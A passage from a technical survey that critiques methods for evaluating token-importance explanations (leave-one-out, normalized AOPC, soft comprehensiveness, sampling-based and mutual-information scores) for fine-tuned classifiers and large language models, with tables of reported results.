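| Beam search for the best order of masking | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| LOO, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| LOO, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Gradient size | 12.2 | 28.5 |

In classifiers trained on masked text, LOO scores clearly separated important tokens from unimportant ones, and on SST-2 LOO came close to a search that directly optimizes the test score. Recalculating the scores after each removal also helps with redundancy, because a word that scored zero at first can score higher once its substitutes are removed.

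Madsen and colleagues claim that masked fine-tuning made LOO more informative, but their experiment doesn't show this because they ran no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. They left it out on the grounds that the test is invalid when masks are unfamiliar to the model. They did compare some gradient methods with earlier results from a version of ROAR that recalculates scores after each removal. Integrated gradients without signs reached 45.3 per cent of the theoretical best on SST-2, up from 32.9 per cent in the earlier results, but they acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the models and tests differ.

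The SST-2 figures also weaken the argument from BoolQ about opposite answers. Signed LOO reached 171.3 per cent of the area an explanation would get by immediately reducing performance to its fully masked level. This implies that performance along LOO's curve was on average about 21 points below that level. Even a classifier trained on masked text moves to the wrong label when masking hides the words that support the right one.

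This can happen because training masks words at random, so the classifier learns which label a fragment usually has when the missing words were chosen by chance. If an analyst removes all the praise from a mixed review, the remaining complaints look like a random sample of a negative review. LOO largely avoids this bias because it masks every position in turn, regardless of the word, but search methods and deletion curves do not.

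### Classifiers that the analyst cannot retrain

Both training methods require access to the classifier's weights and training data, and both produce a new classifier. As with the nearest-neighbour classifier of Wallace and colleagues, the scores directly explain an organisation's decisions only if the organisation uses the new classifier.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) accept this limitation in *F-Fidelity* and use a retrained copy of the classifier only to evaluate explanations. They take the importance scores from the original classifier, fine-tune a copy on randomly masked inputs, and remove the top-ranked features from the copy's input. They never remove a larger share of the input than they masked in training. Unlike ROAR, the method needs only one copy to compare all the explanations, and the training masks contain no information about the labels.

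To test the method, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to a good explanation and checked whether each evaluation ranked the noisier versions lower. On one image dataset, ordinary removal nearly reversed the correct order for one type of explanation, while the retrained copy got it mostly right. On SST-2 and BoolQ, with LSTM classifiers, ordinary removal was already nearly perfect. Zheng and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs may be less of a problem for text, and recommend ordinary removal, the simpler test, when random masking doesn't lower a classifier's accuracy much.

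This is useful evidence against retraining by default, but the test was easy. The versions ranged from no noise to pure noise in steps of 20 per cent, so an evaluation could sort them correctly even if the scores of individual words were badly distorted. Accuracy that stays high under masking is also ambiguous, because redundancy in the text produces the same result.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the company Guide Labs with Madsen among its authors, applies masking during the original training rather than during fine-tuning. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text with anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of its words masked. Users can therefore use the mask token to represent a missing word without retraining the model. The paper defines a token's importance as the change in an output's logit when the mask replaces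 the token. This is LOO measured in logits, which don't saturate as probabilities do.

However, Steerling-8B computes the scores with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from the mask's vector to the word's vector. Training covers only the two ends of this line, because each token is either masked or intact, although the paper describes the line as a path of states the model was trained on. The paper's four interpretability measures all concern the model's internal concepts, so they don't show whether its word scores separate important words from unimportant ones.

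Training on masks also doesn't guarantee that a mask is neutral. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that extra mask tokens lowered the performance of LLaDA, another diffusion language model. Extra masks don't remove any words, so the masks themselves must have caused the drop. Further training with a loss function designed for this problem made the model less sensitive to the number of masks but slightly lowered its performance. Without such a correction, an importance score can still partly reflect the effect of the mask itself, even in a model trained on masks from the beginning.

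## Comparing explanations across models that differ in robustness

The score on a removal test depends on whether the explanation ranks the right tokens first and on how far the classifier's output moves when those tokens are removed. A classifier that hardly reacts to missing words can therefore score low even when the ranking is perfect. Classifiers trained on masked text cope better with missing words, so the lower comprehensiveness that Hase and colleagues found for them does not necessarily mean that their explanations are worse. Several researchers have used removal tests to argue that one model is more interpretable than another, but a difference in scores can also come from a difference in robustness.

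### Masking words until the label changes

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, compared eight classifiers from a public benchmark, one BERT and one RoBERTa for each of four datasets. The datasets were SST-2, tweets about climate change, and two collections of online comments labelled for toxicity. For 200 texts per classifier, they ranked the tokens with integrated gradients and replaced them with the unknown-word token, highest first, until the predicted label changed. The result is a score called fidelity:

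fidelity = 1 − average share of tokens masked when the label changes

If the label never changes, the text counts as fully masked and adds nothing to fidelity. All figures in the table are percentages. Macro F1 measures task performance, with each class weighted equally.

| Dataset and classifier | Macro F1 | Fidelity | Texts whose label never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0 |
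| SST-2, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments, BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0 |
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments, RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0 |
| Civil Comments, BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| Civil Comments, RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0 |
| Climate tweets, BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5 |
| Climate tweets, RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0 |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers perform about equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. Crothers and colleagues point out that about 91 per cent of these comments are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment should not make it toxic. RoBERTa's low fidelity is therefore arguably a strength. If the 200 texts have the same mix of comments, BERT must have switched to "toxic" on most of the harmless ones, and these mistakes raised its fidelity.

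Dividing fidelity by the share of texts whose label changed gives the average fidelity for those texts alone. On them, RoBERTa's label changed after about 16 per cent of the tokens were masked and BERT's after about 67 per cent, which reverses the order of the two classifiers. This doesn't prove that RoBERTa's explanations are better, because the two averages cover different texts. RoBERTa's may be mostly toxic comments with a few insults that are easy to find. Crothers and colleagues say that changing RoBERTa's label takes 88.2 per cent of the tokens on average, but they overlook that the label of 86 per cent of the texts never changed, however many tokens were masked.

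A sensible ranking can get the worst possible score, as in a short example from SST-2. In "The beautiful images and solemn words", the three highest-ranked tokens are "beautiful", "images" and "solemn". Replacing all three with the unknown-word token lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.72. Masking "The" then raises it to 0.86, and masking "and" raises it to 0.95. The predicted label stays positive throughout, so the text adds nothing to the fidelity score.

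### Where masked texts lie

Crothers and colleagues attribute such behaviour to out-of-distribution inputs. For each text, they averaged the token vectors from the classifier's second-to-last layer, then averaged the results over the dataset to find its centre. As they masked more tokens, this centre moved away from its original position for every classifier and dataset. The vectors also became more alike, presumably because the texts contained more copies of the same mask symbol.

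The effect of masking depended heavily on text length. The SST-2 samples averaged 12 tokens, and masking two tokens put texts far from the original data on a two-dimensional map of the vectors. Masking two tokens had little effect on the Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97 tokens, but changing a long comment's label usually took many more masks. By the time the label changed, the long texts could be as far out of distribution for the classifier as the short ones.

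This is good evidence that the classifier represents heavily masked texts differently from unmasked ones, but not that its output on them is arbitrary, since removing the praise from a review should change its vector anyway. Comparing masked reviews with natural reviews that express no opinion would help to separate the effect of lost content from the effect of unfamiliar symbols.

The size of the shift also doesn't reliably predict fidelity. RoBERTa's vectors moved less than BERT's on the Wikipedia comments, which Crothers and colleagues suggest may explain why RoBERTa's labels rarely changed. Its vectors also moved less on the climate tweets (0.34 compared with 0.46, with half of an average tweet masked), but there it had higher fidelity than BERT.

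Some of the difference between models may arise before fine-tuning. In a later version of the study, Crothers and colleagues report that classifiers built on FairBERTa, a model optimized for fairness, consistently score lower than those built on RoBERTa, despite similar performance. With BERT, the classifiers built on the fairness-optimized version score higher.

Unfamiliar inputs probably don't explain every difference, however. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) retrained LSTM and RoBERTa models after masking the top-ranked tokens, so that the models became familiar with masks. They still found that the quality of importance scores depended on the model and the task.

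### Sensitivity, not interpretability

Crothers and colleagues propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking", because the test records how soon masking changes a classifier's output. They compare the test to an adversarial attack, a small change to a text that alters the classifier's label but not the correct one. In their example, replacing "vote" with "election" in a news report about a "recall vote" in Venezuela changes the label from world news to business news, and so does masking "vote". A classifier that kept its label after both changes would be more robust, but its measured fidelity could be lower.

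Earlier research had suggested that adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data, makes models more interpretable. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 more classifiers, four for each of the original eight, using a different kind of attack for each of the four, and found no consistent effect. On unaltered texts, BERT's fidelity for Civil Comments rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the attack. For SST-2, it was 49.1 before adversarial training and between 45.4 and 49.9 afterward.

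They still consider removal tests useful for comparing explanations of a single classifier, although such tests favour methods that remove words in the same way. Before comparing classifiers, they recommend asking whether removing words should change the correct label. They also question whether relying on very few words is desirable, since a model that does so may be less robust or less fair.

### The range of possible scores

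Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, tried to correct the comparison instead of abandoning it. They start from the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the fall in the classifier's output as a tester removes all N tokens one after another:

AOPC(order) = (1/N) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without the first i tokens in the order)], for i = 1 to N

Removing the highest-ranked tokens first gives a version of comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-ranked first gives a version of sufficiency. The highest and lowest AOPC among all possible removal orders are the limits on any explanation's score.

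The limits on comprehensiveness scores depend on how the classifier uses its input. Edin and colleagues give the example of two models that add up four features, one with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and the other with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models return 1 when every feature is present, and in both the weights are perfect importance scores. Yet comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because removing the most important feature first lowers the second model's output by 0.7 and the first model's by only 0.4.

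Redundancy also changes the limits. Classifier B from the worked example needs only one of the three adjectives in "Superb cast, gorgeous photography, brilliant script". A new classifier, D, has a logit of 6 if "superb" is present and 0 otherwise. Both return 0.9975 for the whole review and 0.5 when the words they rely on are removed, a fall of 0.4975.

For D, the most damaging order removes "superb" first, so the output is low at all six steps and AOPC is 0.498. For B, even the most damaging order doesn't remove the last adjective until the third step, so the output is low at only four steps and AOPC cannot exceed 4/6 × 0.4975 = 0.332. The minimum AOPC is 0.083 for both, because under the least damaging order the output doesn't fall until the sixth step.

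Suppose an explanation of B ranks the three adjectives first, which is the best possible order, while an explanation of D wrongly ranks "cast" above "superb". The explanation of D still gets a higher score, 0.415 compared with 0.332 for B.

### Normalization

Edin and colleagues correct for this by measuring where a score lies between the two limits:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

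(The equation printed in the paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but the algorithm beside it subtracts the lower one.)

| Classifier and ranking | Lower limit | Upper limit | AOPC | Normalized AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, all adjectives first | 0.083 | 0.332 | 0.332 | 1.00 |
| D, "superb" second | 0.083 | 0.498 | 0.415 | 0.80 |

Normalization raises the perfect explanation's score, but it only rescales the score of an existing ranking. LOO gives all six words of the review a score of zero for classifier B. If the software breaks the tie in text order, normalized AOPC is 0.33. If it uses the reverse order, "superb" goes last and normalized AOPC is 0, although the importance scores are the same. For classifier C, which ignores the text, the two limits are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero.

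Normalized scores also need to be compared with the scores of a random ranking, because normalization gives the two classifiers the same best and worst scores but doesn't make the scores in between equally hard to reach. In this example, a random order averages 0.25 for B and 0.50 for D, because it is more likely to remove D's one important word early than all three of B's. A normalized comprehensiveness of 0.4 is therefore better than chance for B and worse than chance for D.

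### Finding the limits

The exact method tries every order of the tokens. A text of 12 tokens has about 479 million orders, although they pass through only 4,096 different masked texts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search:

1. Start with no tokens removed.
2. Extend each order in the beam by every token it doesn't yet contain, and run the classifier on each result.
3. Keep the B orders with the largest total fall so far.
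4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the orders contain all the tokens. The best one gives the upper limit.
5. Run the search again, keeping the smallest falls, to find the lower limit.

They double the beam size B until the limits stop changing. Keeping five orders was enough on most datasets. With that setting, processing a text with BERT on a data-centre graphics card took about a minute for 100 tokens and about ten minutes for 512.

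The beam search needed a beam of 1,000 for models trained on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, even though the articles are fairly short. Edin and colleagues suspect that several tokens must be removed together before the output changes. Redundant words would then hinder a beam search just as they hinder Parallel Local Search. If the search misses the most damaging order of removal, it sets the upper limit too low, which inflates the normalized scores of classifiers with redundant evidence.

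### Which rankings changed

Edin and colleagues tested 12 classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, replacing tokens with the mask token, or with an end-of-text token for GPT-2. They calculated exact AOPC limits for short Yelp reviews. The average upper limit was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be near the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

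They then compared rankings before and after normalization on longer texts, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Explanation methods, comprehensiveness | Explanation methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
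| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization usually changed the order of the models more than the order of the explanation methods. The largest change was on AG-News, where the models were BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Under one explanation method, two of these models both had a comprehensiveness of 0.58 before normalization, and 0.85 and 0.95 after it.

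Edin and colleagues say that normalization can radically change results. This claim fits AG-News and the sufficiency scores on Yelp and SST-2, but it is too strong for comprehensiveness on the three sentiment datasets, where correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 mean that only about 4 to 7 per cent of model pairs changed order. They also describe the larger effect on models as consistent across datasets, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception. AG-News and SNLI had only three models each, so a change in the order of one pair changes those correlations a lot.

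Normalization made a bigger difference on short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest this is because long texts contain many tokens that don't affect the output, which brings the limits of different models closer together. The example supports this, since the upper limits would be almost the same (0.481 for B and 0.498 for D) if the review had 60 words but the same evidence.

Large gaps between models can remain after normalization. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best explanation method reached a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT model trained on IMDB but only 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa fits the methods' assumptions less well, such as the assumption that features act independently. Redundancy would violate that assumption, but they did not test for redundancy.

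One paper on normalizing AOPC scores lists eleven studies that compared these scores between models and may need re-evaluation, including the work of Hase and colleagues. Normalization would show how close an explanation comes to the best possible word ranking for each classifier. It would not show whether training with masked inputs had made the evidence redundant or had only reduced odd reactions to masks, because both lower the maximum AOPC score.

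### Removing part of a word's vector

In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) changed how the test removes tokens. Ordinary comprehensiveness treats every token in the selected group alike, even if one scored 0.9 and another 0.2. Their soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency set random elements of every token's vector to zero, and how many depends on the token's importance score. For a token with a score of 0.25 and a vector of 768 elements, soft comprehensiveness zeroes about 192 elements, while soft sufficiency keeps about 192 and zeroes the rest.

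They also divide by the fall in probability when every vector is zero. If negative falls count as zero, their formulas simplify to

soft comprehensiveness = fall after partial removal / fall when all vectors are zero

soft sufficiency = 1 − (fall after partial retention / fall when all vectors are zero)

Higher scores are better on both metrics. This correction takes one extra run instead of a search for limits, but it works only if the classifier becomes less confident when the text is empty. If its confidence barely drops, the denominator is close to zero and the scores become unstable.

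Zhao and Aletras evaluated the measures by diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a measure gives a better score to a real explanation than it gives to random importance scores for the same text. They used five explanation methods based on gradients, attention or internal activations, with BERT models on SST and AG-News, SciBERT on Evidence Inference and RoBERTa on MultiRC.

| Measure | SST | Evidence Inference | AG-News | MultiRC | Average |
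|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better in six of the eight comparisons. But soft comprehensiveness averaged only slightly above the score expected by chance, about 0.5, and soft sufficiency averaged below it. The ordinary versions were well below 0.5, perhaps partly because ties count as failures. Ties are likely when removal doesn't lower the probability, since the formulas then give both explanations the same score.

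Zhao and Aletras claim that the soft versions also help when importance scores are nearly uniform. In one AG-News article, integrated gradients gave the tokens very similar scores, and ordinary comprehensiveness was 0.186 for this explanation and 0.194 for a random one. Soft comprehensiveness separated the two clearly, at 0.997 and 0.003. However, the soft versions respond to the size of the scores as well as their order. If every token scored 0.9, soft comprehensiveness would remove 90 per cent of each vector and soft sufficiency would keep 90 per cent, so the explanation could do very well on both measures without distinguishing one word from another.

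The result therefore depends on how the analyst scales importance scores to lie between 0 and 1. When LOO gives every word a score of zero for classifier B, soft comprehensiveness removes nothing, soft sufficiency removes everything, and both metrics equal zero. These zeros are better than an arbitrary tie-break because they correctly mark the explanation as useless, but they don't show which words the classifier needs.

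The soft versions also have not been tested for comparing models, because each dataset had only one type of classifier. Partly zeroed vectors may disrupt one classifier less than masks do and another classifier more, which would reproduce the problem that Crothers and colleagues found with whole-word masking.

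## Large language models: unchanging answers and repeated evidence

The fine-tuned classifiers in the earlier experiments return a probability for each label, but a chatbot returns text, so an analyst has to get a number from it before measuring the effect of removing a word. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) did this in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* by instructing ChatGPT to classify film reviews and state its confidence.

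### Stated confidence

Huang and colleagues used 100 random test sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and two prompts. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose its most likely next token. Under the explain-first prompt, ChatGPT gave every word and punctuation mark an importance score between −1 and 1, then a label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and a confidence between 0 and 1. Under the predict-first prompt, it gave the label and confidence before the word scores. Both prompts told the model to do its best even if the sentence made no sense, because without this instruction it sometimes refused to judge shortened reviews.

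The researchers computed leave-one-out (LOO) scores by deleting one word at a time and measuring the change in the number ChatGPT stated. They kept the prompt the same throughout because it is in effect part of the classifier. Accuracy was 92 per cent when ChatGPT gave no explanation, 88 per cent with the predict-first prompt and 85 per cent with the explain-first prompt.

The LOO score was exactly zero for 82.6 per cent of words under the explain-first prompt and for 54.5 per cent under the predict-first prompt. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, so about three words per sentence had a nonzero score under the explain-first prompt and about eight under the predict-first prompt.

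The number also changed little when several words were missing. The table shows the results under the explain-first prompt when Huang and colleagues removed words one after another from the review "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever".

| Latest word removed | Stated number |
|---|---|
| none (full review) | 0.90 |
| "ever" | 0.90 |
| "greatest" | 0.80 |
| "family-oriented" | 0.80 |
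| "fantasy-adventure" | 0.80 |
| "One" | 0.50 |

The number then stayed at 0.50 until only a comma was left. Removing "greatest" lowered the number by 0.1, while removing "One" lowered it by 0.3, perhaps because "One of the … movies" usually introduces praise.

Many words had equal scores, so the tests of the explanations had to rank tied words in random order. Removing the word with the highest LOO score changed the label of 18 per cent of reviews under the explain-first prompt and 14 per cent under the predict-first prompt. For a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier, Huang and colleagues cite an average of about 25 per cent from Zhou and Shah. The comprehensiveness of LOO was 0.15 and 0.20 under the two prompts, compared with 0.509 in Zhou and Shah's experiment. That gap reflects both the quality of the rankings and how much each model's output changes when words are removed.

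LOO should by definition score 1 on the rank-correlation test that Zhou and Shah analysed, but here it scored 0.00 and −0.02. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the random ordering of ties, which can't be the whole explanation. If every sentence had the average share of zeros, shuffling those zeros would still leave a correlation of roughly 0.4 under the explain-first prompt and at least 0.7 under the predict-first prompt. Different answers to repeated requests or inconsistent treatment of negative reviews may also have contributed.

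"Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?" concludes that ChatGPT's own word scores perform on par with LIME's and could replace them with less computation. LIME took about 20 minutes per review, even after the number of samples was cut to an average of 183. But the paper acknowledges that its tests may not distinguish good explanations from bad ones, and it reports no random ranking for comparison, so the equal results could mean that the explanations are equally uninformative.

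### A robust model or a coarse number

Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why ChatGPT's number so often stays the same. The model may infer the missing words and treat the gaps as small typing errors, or it may have learned in training to overlook such errors, as people do. Either would make it robust to missing words. ChatGPT also tends to state round values such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which can hide small changes. If its real tendency to call a review positive falls from 0.93 to 0.88 when a word is missing, but it reports only one decimal, it states 0.9 both times and the word scores zero.

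The experiment provides some evidence that the coarseness of ChatGPT's confidence scores matters. Rounding can hide a small change in confidence but not a change of label, and single deletions changed ChatGPT's label only somewhat less often than RoBERTa's. The difference would probably be larger if ChatGPT were robust enough to ignore four out of five words entirely. The share of zeros also fell from 82.6 to 54.5 per cent when the prompt changed but the network's weights did not. This is weaker evidence because the prompt also affects how the model classifies.

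It isn't clear what the number measures. According to the prompts, it should be the model's confidence in its chosen label, but in the test for a label change, any value above 0.5 counts as positive. Huang and colleagues print one negative review, beginning "A hideous, confusing spectacle", with a value of 0.00, which looks like a low probability of "positive". They print another, about a story that "flattens instead of sharpens", with a value of 0.70, which looks like confidence in "negative". If the values are confidence in whichever label the model chose, a word would score zero if deleting it turned a confident "positive" into an equally confident "negative".

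Requesting more decimals doesn't solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues put examples with precise word scores into the prompt, ChatGPT copied the scores. After seeing an example that gave "great" a score of 0.825, it gave "great" exactly 0.825 in a new review. The extra digits therefore contained no information about the new prediction.

### Token log-probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. An analyst with access to these probabilities can end the prompt where the label should come and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative":

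log-odds = ln P("positive" | prompt) − ln P("negative" | prompt)

The LOO score is the fall in this value when a word is removed. In the example above, if the two labels share all the probability, the fall in probability from 0.93 to 0.88 gives a score of about 0.6 in natural log-odds, while the stated confidence gives zero. Huang and colleagues could not calculate the score this way because they had no access to ChatGPT's token probabilities.

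Token probabilities can also give a finer measure of the model's stated confidence. Suppose the model would write "0.9" with probability 0.70 and "0.8" with probability 0.30, and deleting a word changes these probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45. At temperature 0 the model writes "0.9" both times, but the probability-weighted average of the two numbers falls from 0.870 to 0.855.

The log-odds of the label and the model's stated confidence measure different things, since a model can be almost certain to write "positive" and still state a confidence of 0.8. If removing a word changes the log-odds but not the stated confidence, the zero importance score comes from using the stated confidence. If neither changes, a more precise measurement won't help. The model may be ignoring the word, or other words may provide the same evidence, as in classifier B of the worked example.

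For a longer response, the analyst fixes the original wording and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the response so far. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use this probability in a score for text generation. If r is the response and p the prompt,

score of token i = ln P(r | p) − ln Σ q(w) × P(r | p with w in place of token i)

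This resembles input marginalization, but the model under study also supplies the likelihoods q(w), so no separate BERT is needed. A model that writes from left to right doesn't directly give the likelihood of a word in the middle of a prompt. Shilpika and colleagues get it from Bayes' rule:

q(w) ∝ P(w | words before) × P(words after | words before and w)

They try every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of computation. They leave it to future work to restrict the sum to the most likely tokens, as Kim and colleagues did.

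As with input marginalization, highly predictable words always get low scores, because the average includes the original token. The score can be at most −ln q(original), where q(original) is the original token's likelihood. A token with a likelihood of 0.9997 can therefore score at most 0.0003, however much the response depends on it.

Shilpika and colleagues add a measurement that helps to interpret such zeros. They compute the entropy of q, which is low when the rest of the prompt leaves few plausible words for the position. In most of their eight models, tokens with scores between −0.1 and 0.1 had low entropy, so the context largely determined them. In the older GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, many of these tokens had high entropy, meaning that other words could easily have stood there, but the choice between them barely affected the response. Shilpika and colleagues call these "noise tokens" and interpret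 a large number of them as a sign of poor training, but the comparison can't establish this because the eight models differ in many other ways. A score near zero is still fair evidence that the response doesn't depend on which plausible word appears there if the entropy is high, whereas the method has hardly tested the word if the entropy is low.

Shilpika and colleagues also used a negative score to improve a prompt. The prompt introduced a text about the Cassini space probe with the label "Passage", and a small Llama model gave a confused answer to the question that followed. Part of the label had a negative score, meaning that other tokens would have made this answer more likely. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", based on the most likely alternatives, the answer became coherent.

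Shilpika and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can differ slightly between runs on a graphics card even when the generated text is identical, and they use deterministic settings to avoid this. Without such settings, an analyst should run the unaltered prompt several times to find out how small a score is worth interpreting.

### Comparing samples of answers

Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, but users can send the same prompt repeatedly and collect the answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, use such samples to score the words of a prompt in open text generation. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis (DBSA), works as follows:

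1. Use GPT-4 to find near-synonyms for a word in the prompt.
2. Sample answers to the original prompt and to each version with a synonym. The published code draws 40 answers by default.
3. Convert every answer into a vector with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
4. Compute the energy distance between the two sets of vectors.
5. Pool the answers and split them at random 500 times. The share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one is the p-value.
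6. Average the distances and p-values over the synonyms, and over all the places where the word occurs.

If d is the cosine distance between two answers, the energy distance is

E = 2 × mean d(original, changed) − mean d(original, original) − mean d(changed, changed)

The last two terms correct for chance differences between answers to the same prompt. If the synonym makes no difference, E is close to zero. Because answers are compared by their embeddings, two answers that give the same medical advice in different words also count as similar.

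The main evidence is a set of illustrative examples. In a legal contract, the method highlighted terms such as "agreement" and "California" and gave "product" little weight, which Rauba and colleagues consider sensible. In another legal prompt, the answers were sensitive to a person's name, which should have been irrelevant. For a clinical prompt, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues take this to confirm that the model is stable, but failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none, especially when the replacement word was chosen to mean nearly the same thing. They also average several p-values, which adds to the uncertainty because the result is generally not a valid p-value.

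Rauba and colleagues also compared how seven models rank the words and found correlations from −0.07 to 0.44. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they name as an example of closer agreement, had a correlation of only 0.14. The models may respond to different words, as they believe, but sampling noise would also produce low correlations. Scoring the same model twice with fresh samples would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

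For classification, the energy distance simplifies in a revealing way. If the only possible answers are "positive" and "negative", and D is the distance between them, then

E = 2D × (share of "positive" answers, original − share of "positive" answers, changed)²

This is the square of an ordinary difference in probability, estimated from samples. Squaring makes small effects smaller, and they may not appear in the sample at all. In the worked example, removing a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9975 to 0.9820. With 40 answers for each version, there is about a 44 per cent chance that all 80 are "positive" and the score is zero. Token log-odds would show the change clearly. Sampling is a good substitute when the answers are long and varied, but it works poorly when a model almost always gives the same short answer.

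Replacing a word with a near-synonym also tests something different from deleting it. Changing "superb" to "excellent" should not change a good sentiment classifier's answer, even if "superb" is the only evidence in the review. A high score shows that the exact wording matters, which is useful in an audit, but a low score is weak evidence about whether the answer depends on the word being there. An analyst could test that by deleting the word and keeping the same estimator, since the method accepts any change to the prompt.

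### Repeated passages in long prompts

Prompts for language models often contain repeated information. A system that searches for documents before answering may retrieve two overlapping passages, and an instruction may appear both at the start and in a summary of the earlier conversation. Removing one copy then has little effect on the output. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that a low score for such a copy is correct. Their method, RISE (unrelated to the 2018 image method of the same name), scores whole units such as passages, instructions and questions.

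If C is one unit and T is the model's output, RISE starts from the conditional mutual information

Δ(C) = I(C; T | all other units)

This measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the rest of the prompt. RISE then divides by the total for all units, so that the scores add up to 1:

RISE(C) = Δ(C) / (sum of Δ over all units)

If a passage appears twice, each copy adds no information to the other, so Δ is zero for both. Sengupta and colleagues state this as a corollary. If every unit has a duplicate, the total is also zero. They add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so every unit scores zero.

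The corollary conflicts with other claims in the paper. Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the method with three people giving directions to a café. Two say to turn left, and the explanation is supposed to credit the first and ignore the second as a repeat, but the definition gives both a score of zero. Similarly, adding a redundant copy of a useful passage reduces the original's score to zero, which contradicts their proposition that adding redundant material leaves the scores of the original units unchanged.

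They tested the method on GPT-2, which generated answers to questions from SQuAD. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt and kept only cases in which the answer stayed the same, so any change in the scores had to come from the explanation. In the next table, Dup-Split and SplitIndex measure how far credit spreads over copies or overlapping passages, and lower is better. The removal test compares how much the answer's log-probability falls when the two top-ranked units are removed with how much it falls when the two bottom-ranked units are removed. "Perturbation" means removing units and measuring the change.

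| Measure | Attention weights | Perturbation | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the ranking (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Overlap of the top five units (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Dup-Split | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Removal test (higher is better) | −3.15 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| SplitIndex | 0.8445 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |

Sengupta and colleagues claim that RISE suppresses redundancy better than the alternatives, but attention weights have a lower Dup-Split. A separate breakdown gives RISE a Dup-Split of 0.07 under duplication, and they do not explain why this differs so much from 0.50. In the last two rows, which cover 30 examples, RISE and perturbation have identical results, including the standard deviations. The perturbation method there is leave-one-unit-out, which is LOO applied to larger pieces of text. On this evidence, LOO already has the same advantage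 over attention as RISE.

In another example, perturbation assigned 92 per cent of the credit to the question and RISE assigned it almost none. Sengupta and colleagues argue that removing the question disrupts any answer, so its high score reflects the structure of the prompt. This is a reasonable objection to removal, but it is hard to reconcile with their own definition, because a question that can't be inferred from the passages should provide a lot of information about the answer.

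### Dividing credit among copies

Other methods share the credit. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 when the prompt contains a certain passage and 0.2 when it doesn't, and extra copies make no difference. (These numbers are invented.)

| Copies in the prompt | LOO score of each copy | Shapley value of each copy | Fall when all copies go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
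| 2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

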